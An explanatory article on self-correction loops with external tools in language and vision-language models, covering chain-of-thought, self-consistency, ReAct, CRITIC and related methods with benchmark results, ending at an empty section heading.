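# Self-correction loops with external tools in language and vision-language models

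## What a self-correction loop is

In a self-correction loop, an AI system produces an output or a step towards one, gets feedback on it, and revises it, repeating the process until it meets a stopping rule. Most of the early designs date from 2022 and 2023, when researchers were trying to stop language models from making fluent but false statements. Many loops give the model an outside tool, such as a search engine or a program interpreter, because a model that rereads its own answer can check it only against its own knowledge. Later designs apply the same process to images, checking a model's description of a photograph or testing whether a generated image matches the request.

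### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token based on its context, which contains the prompt (the instructions and question) and the tokens generated so far. The probability of the k-th token is P(tₖ | prompt, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁). Software picks a token, adds it to the context and runs the model again.

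Self-correction is possible because a model's output depends on its context. Adding a search result or a criticism of the last answer to the context can change the next answer without retraining. A false statement early in an answer also stays in the context, and later tokens build on it.

Nothing in the procedure checks a statement against the world. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as true but that the facts, or an image, do not support. Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, note that models even cite sources that do not exist, and that people often find such inventions hard to spot. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute the problem to the statistics of training, which produce errors where a model cannot tell true statements from false ones, and to grading, because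 most benchmarks reward a lucky guess over an admission of uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations: a mathematical argument that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input, and the tendency of human raters to reward answers that agree with them. It also cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are right. If that ability carried over to open questions, a model could catch some of its errors without a tool.

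Two methods from 2022 improved answers without any tool, and both are recurring baselines in later work on loops. The older is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains worked examples and the model generates intermediate steps before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) show a model answering how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the prompt's example, a question about tennis balls, included only the final answer, the model answered 27. When the example also included the arithmetic, the model generated 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

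Control experiments by Wei and colleagues help to explain the gain. Replacing the steps with a row of dots, which gave the model extra computation but no words, did about as well as ordinary prompting, and so did putting the reasoning after the answer. The steps apparently help only when they come first and the answer can build on them. Even a small error in the steps can lead to a wrong answer. Among 50 wrong answers that the researchers examined by hand, 46% came from chains that were almost correct, with a slip such as a calculation error or one missing step. Ideally, a checker would catch such errors.

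*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that randomly samples many chains of thought for the same question and keeps the most common final answer. For sampled answers a₁ to aₘ, it returns the value a that maximises Σ 1(aᵢ = a). This is a majority vote, though a plurality is enough. With 40 samples per question, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems.

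Voting works because correct samples agree on one answer, while wrong ones tend to scatter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the correct answer can therefore win even when only 30% of a model's samples are right. For example, if 12 of 40 samples give the correct number and the other 28 are spread over a dozen wrong ones, the correct number wins. But if the 28 wrong samples share a misconception and all give the same number, that number wins, and drawing more samples makes the same error more likely.

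*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does not count self-consistency as self-correction, because it doesn't revise any answer in response to feedback. The paper treats self-consistency as a baseline that a self-correction loop should beat. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds that the comparison should give both methods the same amount of computation, since both call the model several times.

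### Tool calls and images

Neither method brings in new information. The model needs a tool call for that. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." A developer lists the available tools in the prompt, describing each one and the inputs it accepts. The model generates a structured request, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the context.

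OpenAI's *Function calling* gives the example of a question about the weather in Paris. The model generates a call to a function named get_weather with "Paris" as the location. The developer's program runs the function and sends the result, 25 degrees Celsius, back to the model in a second request. The model then states the temperature in a sentence. The result is an observation, the term for whatever a tool or environment returns, which can be text, an image or a file. Wrong or hostile observations enter the model's context the same way correct ones do.

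The model may then request another tool, so tool use is itself a loop. With Anthropic's client-side tools, the loop runs for as long as the model keeps requesting tools. It becomes a self-correction loop only when an observation is relevant to something the model has already produced and can lead the model to revise it. Fetching the temperature in Paris to answer a question about the weather is not self-correction, because the model has not yet produced an answer to revise.

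A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. In most designs, an encoder turns the image into a series of numerical vectors, which the language model processes alongside the tokens of the question. A VLM can therefore also hallucinate about images, for example by reporting a dog that is not in the picture. The loop can also use evidence from the image, because a tool can crop or enlarge part of it. In *LOCI* (2026), one agent generates Python code that crops a region of the image, and a separate critic judges the crop. The critic's comments guide the next attempt, and the cycle repeats until the crops contain enough information to answer the question.

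### The parts of a loop

Pan and colleagues compare correction to medical treatment, in which the model that produced the output is the patient, a critic makes the diagnosis, and a refiner provides the treatment. With a source of evidence and a stopping condition added, the loop has five parts.

- The generator produces a first output y₀ from the input x.
- The source of evidence returns observations e, for example search results or the error message from a program.
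- The critic takes x, y₀ and e and produces a critique f, a statement of what is wrong or right with the output. A component that judges whether an output is acceptable is a verifier, and the critic often does both jobs.
- The reviser takes x, y₀ and f and produces a new output y₁.
- The stopping rule either sends y₁ round again or releases it.

One language model can fill several of these roles under different prompts. Some systems skip the written critique and revise the first output directly.

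*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that checks answers with tools and then revises them. In one example, the question is who the chief fire officer of Hertfordshire Fire and Rescue Service is, and the generator answers Darryl Keen.

The same model now critiques the answer, prompted with "What's the problem with the above answer?" It first judges the answer plausible, since the question asks for a name and Darryl Keen is a name. Then it generates a search query, and the result describes the fire service without naming its chief. A second query, based on the proposed answer, returns a page that describes Keen as a retired chief officer who held the post until July 2021. According to the critique, this is consistent with the answer, but somebody may have taken over since. A third search shows that Alex Woodman was appointed in September 2021. The model then concludes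 that the evidence contradicts the answer, and the reviser produces a new one that lists Woodman as chief since September 2021 and Keen as chief until July 2021.

The loop nearly missed the error. The first two searches found nothing that named a successor, and a critic that stopped there would have approved an outdated answer. The search tool returned the right page only because the model had generated a query for it.

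A critique can be a number or a piece of text. Pan and colleagues observe that a number is easy to use for ranking candidates but often has too little detail to guide a repair. A score of 0.2 would mark the Keen answer as bad without showing where the fault is. Programs can also supply this detail. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes AlphaVerus, a system that turns a formal verifier's localised error messages into critiques of generated code.

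For factual questions, Gou and colleagues allowed at most three rounds of correction and stopped sooner if the answer stayed the same for two consecutive corrections. That rule detects a stable answer, which may still be wrong. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) separates loops that end on a judgement of quality from loops that end when a deterministic check passes, such as a suite of software tests. It also warns that a loop without a stopping criterion can over-edit its output or oscillate between versions. Even with a sensible limit, accuracy can rise for a few rounds and then fall, because the verifier may accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, and the reviser makes errors of its own. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) treats this difficulty as a decision problem.

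### Checking each step, or checking the finished answer

The fire-service loop started from a complete answer. Kamoi and colleagues call this post-hoc correction and contrast it with generation-time correction, where feedback arrives while the answer is still being generated. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combines reasoning and action during generation. In the Hertfordshire example, such a system would reason that it needs the current chief's name, search for it, read Woodman's name and answer, possibly without ever generating Keen's name.

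Feedback on each reasoning step can stop an error before later steps depend on it. This matters most for multi-hop questions, which require the model to link several facts. For these questions, *SAFE* (2026) uses a separate verifier to compare every reasoning step with the supplied evidence. When a step fails, the verifier's feedback guides the generator back to what the evidence supports. The drawback is that every step has to be checked, including the many that were correct.

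Kamoi and colleagues judge post-hoc correction to be more flexible and suited to a wider range of tasks. It needs only the finished text, so it works on a model that outsiders can reach only through an interface. But the critic has to find the fault in a complete and often persuasive text. *SAFE* cites work by Tyen and colleagues (2024) in which models without guidance frequently failed to locate their own logical errors. A system can use both designs. For example, Gou and colleagues also ran their checker on answers that a model had built step by step with search.

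### Where the feedback comes from

In intrinsic self-correction, a model is prompted to review its answer without new outside evidence, using only the knowledge that produced the answer. This can help when the model had the right knowledge but used it badly, as with a slip in arithmetic. It could not have helped in the Hertfordshire example if the model's training data ended before Woodman's appointment.

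External feedback is evidence from outside the model, such as a search result, a program's output, or the boxes that an object detector draws on a photograph. Pan and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, also count comments from a second model as external. But a second model that reads only the same question and answer adds another judgement without new evidence. That judgement can still be useful, because when the same model generates and critiques an answer, it brings the same biases to both tasks and may overlook the same error. *LOCI* gives this reason for keeping its critic separate from the agent that crops the image.

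Oracle feedback uses the known correct answer. Huang and colleagues found that some influential early experiments had relied on it, and readers often did not notice how it affected the results. The experimenters compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the loop as soon as the two matched. Correct answers were therefore never revised, so revision could raise accuracy but not lower it. Outside an experiment there is no answer key, and with one there would be little need for the model. These results are best read as an upper limit on what a loop could achieve if it always stopped at the right time.

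Even that reading holds only if the answer key is right. In the Hertfordshire case, the benchmark still listed Darryl Keen as the correct answer, so the revised answer failed the exact-match test and received partial credit of 0.33. An oracle stopping rule would have ended the loop at the first answer, before any search.

### The problem in 2022

When the first of these loops appeared, reasoning and tool use were largely separate lines of research, and each tended to fail in its own way. Yao and colleagues examined chain-of-thought answers to HotpotQA, a benchmark of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia articles. In a sample of 50 wrong answers, 56% failed because the model had invented a fact or a reasoning step. Of 50 correct answers, 14% also contained an invented fact or step. The model received no outside information as it reasoned, so a fact it invented in the first step became a premise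 for the rest.

Models that acted without written reasoning failed differently. In a text game set in a simulated household, a model that generated only actions looked for a pepper shaker in a sink basin that did not contain one, then kept issuing commands as though it did. Yao and colleagues report that such models also failed to break a goal into smaller goals, or lost track of the state of the room. On a HotpotQA question, an action-only model had the evidence from its searches in its context but wrote no intermediate text to work out what it meant, and did not reach the correct answer.

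Two earlier systems had put observations into a language model's context. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 on human demonstrations and preferences to search the web in a text-only browser, collect quotations and answer with references, though without explicit reasoning between actions. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) gave a robot's language-model planner written reports of whether the last action had succeeded, what objects were in view and what a person had replied, so that the planner could retry a failed step or change the plan.

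## 2022: ReAct joins reasoning to action

WebGPT and Inner Monologue gave a language model observations but little room to reason about them. ReAct (from "reason" and "act"), introduced by Yao and colleagues, prompts a single model to write out its reasoning between tool calls, so that it can revise its reasoning after each observation and use it to choose the next call. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, this loop is still the dominant scaffold for agents (systems in which a model chooses a series of actions).

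### Thoughts as actions

At step t, the model has a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) of observations o and actions a. A policy π(aₜ | cₜ) assigns a probability to each possible next action. Usually the actions come from a fixed set A, such as the moves a game accepts. The right action may depend on several steps of inference from the context, and a model that can only act has nowhere to write those steps down.

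ReAct expands the action set A to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action âₜ from L, called a thought, is added to the context to give cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), which can change the next action. A thought does not affect the environment and returns no observation.

A thought might set out a plan, extract a fact from a page, or note that a search has failed. In the last case, ReAct works as a self-correction loop, with the observation as evidence, the thought as critique, and the next action as revision. No separate critic checks the result, and the loop ends when the model answers or runs out of steps.

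Because L has no limit, a system would struggle to learn useful thoughts from scratch, so Yao and colleagues relied on what PaLM-540B had already learned from text. Without changing the model's weights, they put a few worked examples in the prompt. People had written these examples by solving a task and typing their thoughts alongside their actions. When the model answers questions, it produces a thought before every action. Games and shopping tasks can take dozens of actions, so thoughts are sparse there and the model decides when to produce one.

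### One question, step by step

To answer questions, the model used a Wikipedia tool with three actions. Search returns the first five sentences of the article with a given name, or five similar titles if no such article exists. Lookup returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given string, like the Find command in a browser. Finish submits an answer. Yao and colleagues deliberately chose a tool that finds less than a good search engine would, because they wanted the model to reason about what to look for.

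One of the six examples in the HotpotQA prompt concerns the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building. The task is to find the elevation range of the area that the orogeny's eastern sector extends into. The first thought is a plan to find the orogeny, then the area, then the area's elevation range. A search for "Colorado orogeny" returns a definition. The next thought is that the definition does not mention an eastern sector, so the next action is to look up "eastern sector" on the page. The result shows that the sector extends into the High Plains.

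The model then searches for "High Plains" and gets a poor result, because the name refers to two distinct regions. It reasons that it should search for "High Plains (United States)" instead. That article gives an elevation range of around 1,800 to 7,000 feet, which the model uses as its answer. This small correction has all the parts of a self-correction loop: a poor result, a judgement about why it was poor and a better query.

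A person wrote that trace, so it shows the behaviour the prompt is meant to produce. PaLM's own output on a claim from FEVER, a benchmark of claims to check against Wikipedia, shows how the format can change the verdict. The claim was that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model generated the question of whether the film dated from 2010, answered yes and accepted the claim. With actions but no thoughts, it searched for the film and still accepted the claim. With ReAct, it ran the same search, generated a thought that the page gave the year as 2007, and rejected the claim.

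### Results on questions and claims

To compare formats fairly, Yao and colleagues made the other prompts by deleting parts of the ReAct examples. Removing the actions and observations left a chain-of-thought prompt, removing the thoughts left an acting-only prompt, and removing all three left a standard prompt with just questions and answers. The model never received the supporting passages. The prompts for FEVER, where the answer is "supports", "refutes" or "not enough info", contained three examples. For self-consistency, they sampled 21 chains of thought per question.

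| Method (PaLM-540B) | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Self-consistency | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Self-consistency, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| ReAct, then self-consistency | 35.1 | 62.0 |

ReAct beat acting alone on both benchmarks but beat chain-of-thought only on FEVER. On HotpotQA it scored slightly below even the standard prompt, which has the model answer directly without looking anything up. Yao and colleagues explain the FEVER result by noting that a true and a false claim may differ by one detail, such as a year, so retrieving the exact fact helps more there. Both benchmarks were still far from solved. The best systems trained specifically for them scored 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on FEVER.

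The highest scores came from combining ReAct with self-consistency, starting with one and switching to the other when needed. A system that starts with ReAct switches to self-consistency if it has no answer within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER; longer runs did not help. A system that starts with self-consistency switches to ReAct if the most common answer gets fewer than half the votes (ten or fewer out of 21 samples), which suggests that the model's own knowledge may not be enough to answer the question.

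These combinations needed only three to five samples to match self-consistency with 21. However, they switch methods only when ReAct returns no answer or the self-consistency vote is split. They don't switch if ReAct quickly submits a wrong answer or if most of the samples contain the same mistake.

### Why ReAct failed

Yao and colleagues then read 200 HotpotQA traces by hand, 50 with correct answers and 50 with wrong ones for each of ReAct and chain-of-thought. Invented facts or reasoning steps caused 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of the ReAct failures. Access to Wikipedia removed the largest source of error in this sample, though finding no cases in 50 would be unsurprising even if the true rate were a few per cent.

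Reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for chain-of-thought, and another 23% followed searches that returned nothing useful. In most of the rest (29%), the answer was right but did not match the benchmark's wording, such as "Israeli" where the label was "Israel-American". Yao and colleagues attribute much of the difference in reasoning errors to ReAct's format, because switching between thoughts, actions and observations leaves the model less free to organise an argument. One HotpotQA question named nine performers from *Hairspray* and asked about an actress who appeared with them. The model planned to look up all nine, starting with Harvey Fierstein and Linda Hart, although searching for *Hairspray* would have been more direct.

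Correct answers sometimes came with faulty reasoning, too. ReAct's reasoning contained something invented in 6% of its correct answers, compared with 14% for chain-of-thought. When asked which of two board games came out first, *San Marco* or *About Time*, the model found a page about a district of Venice for the first title and no page for the second. It then stated from memory that *About Time* was a 2013 film and concluded that *San Marco* was older. The benchmark counted this answer as correct, although the model should have searched again when it found no page.

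The failure most relevant to self-correction was repetition. ReAct often generated the same thought and action again and received the same observation. Yao and colleagues counted this as a reasoning error because the model had failed to work out what to do next. They suspected the cause was greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Greedy decoding has no randomness to break a cycle, and each pass adds another copy of the failed step to the context. The context therefore contained evidence that the step was not working, but the model never used it to produce a critique. A step limit can end such a run without correcting the error.

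### Household tasks, shopping and fine-tuning

The gains were larger when the model had to act for longer. ALFWorld, the text game behind the pepper-shaker example, has six types of household task, such as cleaning an object and putting it somewhere. A game can have more than 50 locations. For each task type, the researchers wrote three worked examples and made six prompts, each using a different ordered pair of examples. They then tested the prompts on 134 unseen games. ReAct's best prompt solved 71%, against 45% for the best acting-only prompt and 37% for BUTLER, an agent trained on about 100,000 expert demonstrations per task type. The choice of examples mattered a good deal. ReAct averaged 57% over the six prompts, and its worst run solved 48%, still more than the best acting-only run.

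In one game, the task was to put a clean knife on a countertop. Without thoughts, the model picked up a knife and tried to clean it while standing at a countertop, and the game returned "Nothing happens." It then kept circling the same countertops and repeating the failed commands. With ReAct, the model picked up the knife, wrote a thought that the next step was to go to the sink, and finished the task.

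Writing more text was not enough by itself. Yao and colleagues also tried a version, modelled on Inner Monologue, that could only restate the goal and the current subgoal in its thoughts. With its best prompt, this version solved 53% of games. In the knife game, it put the dirty knife on the countertop, then kept trying to put it there.

On WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, the model saw one worked example and then had to buy items that met written requests. ReAct met every requirement in 40.0% of 500 test requests, compared with 30.1% for acting without reasoning and 59.6% for expert humans.

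Smaller models had trouble learning the format from examples. ReAct did worst of the four prompting styles on HotpotQA with the 8-billion- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM. Yao and colleagues then fine-tuned these models, adjusting their weights on 3,000 ReAct traces that ended in correct answers. This made ReAct the best of the four. The fine-tuned 8B model beat every prompting method on the 62B model, and the fine-tuned 62B model beat every prompting method on the 540B model. The researchers argue that training on bare answers or chains of thought teaches a model to memorise facts, some possibly false, while training on ReAct traces teaches it to look facts up.

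### What happens when the prompt changes

The 2022 experiments compared whole formats, so they could not show which part of the prompt produced the gain on ALFWorld. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested the parts separately in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, changing only the worked examples. They ran two versions of GPT-3.5 on all 134 games, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on 60 games each.

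Some of the changes altered the position or content of the thoughts. The researchers gathered all the thoughts into a single plan at the start of each example, and in another version also removed the names of objects and places. They reversed the order of the sentences within each thought. They replaced useful thoughts with a placebo, a stock phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step. They also added failed actions to the examples, with and without an explanation of the failure.

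Other changes made the examples less like the task. The researchers replaced 36 names with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", or changed the goal location and added pointless repeated actions. They also tried examples that went straight to the object without exploring. In other tests, they replaced one or both examples with ones from a different task type, or supplied one example of each of the six types. The table gives the success rates for the most informative changes.

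| Change to the examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | GPT-3.5 Instruct (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Claude 3 Opus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original ReAct prompt) | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Failed actions added | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
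| One example from another task type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
| Both examples from another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

For the three OpenAI models, a plan at the start worked better than thoughts spread between actions. Placebo thoughts did about as well as real ones for the GPT-3.5 models and better for GPT-4, though they cut Claude's score by almost half. When both examples came from another task type, every model's score collapsed. Verma and colleagues conclude that neither the interleaving nor the content of the thoughts explains ReAct's performance on such tasks. They think the models were retrieving and adapting a pattern from a very similar example, which is a much weaker ability than reasoning about what to do.

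Interleaving was clearly unnecessary in ALFWorld, but that isn't evidence against thinking itself, because a plan made at the start is still a thought. Such plans also suit ALFWorld because nothing in the house changes unless the agent changes it. Some of the differences are small. Claude's drop from 56.6% to 50%, for example, is four games out of 60.

The collapse in the last row probably has more than one cause. The prompt contained no list of commands, so the model had to learn them from the examples. For tasks that required putting an object somewhere, the substitute examples showed how to examine an object under a lamp, which does not use the "put" command, so a model could fail because it had not seen the command. But missing commands cannot be the whole explanation. When GPT-3.5 Instruct had to place two objects and had examples of placing only one, its success rate fell from 52% to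 9%, although the examples contained every command it needed.

The weakness also appears outside ReAct. With all the thoughts at the start, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when both examples came from another task type. This looks like a general risk of teaching a model a task through two examples.

A revised study by the same researchers, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added the acting-only comparison. Acting alone beat ReAct by 70.0% to 26.7% with a version of GPT-4 and by 34.3% to 27.6% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but lost to it with GPT-3.5 Instruct and Claude. The revision also covered WebShop, where ReAct scored between about 1% and 7% with six models, far below PaLM's 40%. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the scores were low because their randomly sampled requests had less in common with the worked example. That explanation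 seems insufficient, since the original study also used one example for 500 requests. No other format scored above 9%, so the WebShop results are weak evidence about which format is better.

### Later models on the same tasks

Verma and colleagues tested only planning tasks, so their re-examination does not affect the results on HotpotQA and FEVER. A search result can supply a fact the model lacks, regardless of where its planning skill comes from. The claim that thoughts themselves improve action is more doubtful, though some later experiments on ALFWorld conflict with the 2024 findings.

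In *ReflAct*, Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) found that thoughts helped all four models they tried. GPT-4o solved 85.1% of games with ReAct and 76.1% without thoughts, while Llama 3.1 70B solved 81.3% with ReAct and 53.7% without thoughts. Using the thoughts to reflect on the current state in relation to the goal, instead of to plan the next action, raised GPT-4o from 85.1% to 93.3% and Llama 3.1 8B from 29.1% to 60.5%.

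Kim and colleagues also measured how a thought affects the next action. They used entropy, H = −Σ π(a | c) log π(a | c), which is high when a model spreads its probability over many actions and low when it favors one. For Llama 3.1 8B, average entropy fell from 1.23 without thoughts to 0.30 with ReAct. Thoughts made the model much more decisive, but a wrong thought could lead it to favor the wrong action, and ReAct lost some games that the same model won without thinking. In one, the model was looking for a bar of soap. It picked up a soap bottle from a cabinet, put it back, then planned to search the same cabinet again, which led to a loop.

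*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports similar harm in agents with search and code tools. Explicit thinking sometimes led a model to do a calculation in its reasoning instead of calling the code tool it needed. In other cases, a model with a strong prior belief searched for confirmation of it instead of writing a neutral query.

These studies do not settle whether newer models depend as heavily on matching examples, because Kim and colleagues varied the thoughts but not how closely the examples matched the task. Newer models were still sensitive to format. GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld in tests by Bhambri and colleagues, who found that it added justifications the game could not parse. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 got stuck repeating invalid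 commands under ReAct, while a large Qwen3 model averaged 61%. Worked examples are not always necessary. *ReAct Prompting*, an online guide, demonstrates the loop with a search engine and a calculator but no examples.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning no longer need examples in the prompt, and they solve about 90% of ALFWorld games. But Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, show that ALFWorld requires very little observation. Their script visits places in a fixed order, based on where objects usually were in the training games, and checks only whether the target is there. It solved all 134 unseen games. ReAct's thoughts in 2022 often listed likely places to search, so some of its advantage may have come from keeping the model to a sensible routine, with little correction involved.

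Chen and Chen tested correction directly by making 30% of attempts to handle an object fail. The script's success rate fell to 33.6%, and adding one rule, to repeat any action that got the reply "Nothing happens", brought it back to 100%. The strongest trained agent repeated a failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. It still solved 87.3% of games, usually because it discovered the failure later, when the next action was impossible. Such failures never occurred in its training, so it may not have learned to respond to them.

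## 2023: CRITIC checks answers with tools, then revises them

ReAct relied on the model to detect its own failures, but the model often repeated them. In spring 2023, several research groups made critique a separate step and passed the result to a reviser. Their designs differ mainly in where the critic gets its information.

### Self-Refine, Reflexion and Self-Debug

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), all the feedback comes from the model. The same model is prompted separately to draft an output, criticise it and rewrite it, and the last two steps are repeated up to four times. This worked well where quality is partly a matter of taste. When the researchers compared pairs of dialogue responses without knowing which was which, they preferred the refined one in 48% of cases and the unrefined one in 20%. On grade-school maths, ChatGPT's score rose only from 74.8% to 75.0%,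 and in 94% of cases its critique was that everything looked good.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) revises whole attempts. It ran a ReAct agent on a task, had a model write a lesson after each failure, and put up to three lessons in the prompt for the next attempt. In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It took the mug from a desk that also held a lamp, went to look for a lamp elsewhere and failed. The lesson recorded which desk had the lamp, and the second attempt succeeded in three actions. A rule triggered a lesson when the agent got the same response to the same action more than three times, or took more than 30 actions. This rule catches the repetition that ReAct got stuck in, and with it the agent solved 130 of 134 games over 12 rounds of retries. On HotpotQA, the gains depended on oracle feedback, because the answer key determined when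 to retry.

Self-Debug uses the results of running programs as evidence. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) had the model explain its code line by line before judging it, a practice programmers call rubber duck debugging. In one example, a database query should list customers who have both an order marked "On Road" and one marked "Shipped". The first query used OR, and its explanation did not match the question. The second used AND and returned an empty table, because a single order cannot have two statuses. The third correctly took the overlap of two lists.

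### The algorithm

CRITIC can use any tool that takes text and returns text. Its algorithm takes a question x, a prompt ℘ containing worked examples, a model M with fixed weights, a set of tools T and a maximum number of rounds n. Gou and colleagues use ⊕ for joining pieces of text and P_M for the model's probability distribution over outputs.

1. The model generates an initial answer, ŷ₀ ~ P_M(· | ℘ ⊕ x).
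2. The model checks the current answer ŷᵢ with the tools and produces a critique, cᵢ ~ P_M(· | ℘ ⊕ x ⊕ ŷᵢ, T). The critique contains the observations as well as the model's comments on them.
3. If cᵢ indicates that ŷᵢ is correct, the algorithm returns ŷᵢ and stops.
4. Otherwise, the model generates a revision, ŷᵢ₊₁ ~ P_M(· | ℘ ⊕ x ⊕ ŷᵢ ⊕ cᵢ), and goes back to step 2.
5. After n revisions, the algorithm returns ŷₙ.

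If the loop reaches its limit, it returns the last revision without checking it. The experiments also departed from step 3. For questions and mathematics, the loop stopped early only when the answer stopped changing, and the prompts had the model write out an answer even when its critique listed no errors.

This sometimes produced a correct answer despite a bad critique. One problem asks what percentage of a class of 20 students take hip-hop if 20% take contemporary dance, 25% of the remainder take jazz and the rest take hip-hop. The first program subtracted 20 and 25 from 100 and returned 55%. The critique approved every line of the code. The model then generated a new program anyway, which returned the correct 60%. Step 3 as published would have returned 55%, so the improvement came from the second attempt, not the critique.

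### Search, Python and Perspective

For factual questions, the tool is a Google search that opens the top result and returns at most 400 characters of it. The model checks whether its answer is plausible and then whether it is true, as in the Hertfordshire example, with a limit of seven interactions.

For mathematics, the first answer is a Python program and the tool is the Python interpreter. The interpreter returns an error message if the program fails, and otherwise returns the value of a variable called "answer". CRITIC allows up to four corrections. Gou and colleagues generated the first program greedily but sampled the revisions at random to avoid loops.

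In the toxicity task, the model must continue a piece of text without writing anything offensive. The tool is Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for overall toxicity and for attributes such as insult, profanity and threat. The critique is a fixed sentence with the highest-scoring attribute and its score filled in, for example "The text has 39% toxicity of insult". The model then writes new continuations, up to four, until the overall score is below 10%.

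### Two rounds on one problem

In a problem from GSM8K, Mark is choosing between two venues for a party. The first costs $200 plus $5 a head for food, and the second costs $25 a head with food included. The question is how many guests, g, would make the costs equal. Solving 200 + 5g = 25g gives g = 10.

The first program contained a muddled equation with an undefined number of guests, and the interpreter returned a type error. The critique was right that the program should set the two costs equal and solve for the number of guests, but the revised program divided 200 by 25 + 5 and returned 6.67. The second critique was that a party cannot have a fraction of a guest. The next program divided 200 by 25 − 5, rounded up and returned 10.

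The critique established only that 6.67 was an impossible answer. Neither it nor the interpreter identified the wrong sign. The model then reworked the sum, but if it had rounded 6.67 up to 7 instead, the result would have passed the same check.

### Results

Gou and colleagues tested the search version on 500 questions each from HotpotQA, TriviaQA (trivia) and AmbigNQ (everyday questions with several acceptable answers). They tested the Python version on GSM8K, SVAMP (simple arithmetic word problems) and TabMWP (problems about tables), and the toxicity version on 1,000 harmless-looking prompts that tend to draw out offensive continuations. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 50% for toxicity.

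CRITIC used ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. For their first answers, the models used chain-of-thought prompting on questions and wrote a single program for mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | ChatGPT, first answer | ChatGPT, CRITIC | ChatGPT, CRITIC without tool | text-davinci-003, first answer | text-davinci-003, CRITIC | text-davinci-003, CRITIC without tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
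| AmbigNQ, exact match (%) | 51.8 | 62.0 | 55.2 | 44.2 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| TriviaQA, exact match (%) | 72.9 | 75.1 | 73.5 | 67.4 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| HotpotQA, exact match (%) | 32.7 | 40.3 | 33.1 | 33.7 | 38.7 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K, accuracy (%) | 72.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 68.3 |
| SVAMP, accuracy (%) | 82.0 | 83.3 | 82.0 | 84.0 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| TabMWP, accuracy (%) | 75.0 | 89.0 | 87.0 | 64.6 | 87.6 | 84.9 |
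| Toxicity probability (lower is better) | 0.192 | 0.040 | 0.223 | 0.210 | 0.045 | 0.227 |

With tools, CRITIC improved on the first answer in 13 of the 14 comparisons, and most of the gain came in the first two or three rounds. On factual questions, it also beat a self-consistency vote over ten samples in five of six cases. The exception was TriviaQA with ChatGPT, where the vote scored 75.4%. The vote didn't use search, so this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of new evidence from the benefit of critique.

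ReAct had the same search tool as CRITIC, but with ChatGPT it scored 63.7% on TriviaQA, compared with 72.9% for chain-of-thought, which worked from memory. Running CRITIC on ReAct's answers raised the score to 75.5%. Search alone was evidently not enough, and a weak search result could displace something the model already knew. Gou and colleagues attribute CRITIC's advantage to combining the model's own knowledge with outside evidence.

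### How much the tools contributed

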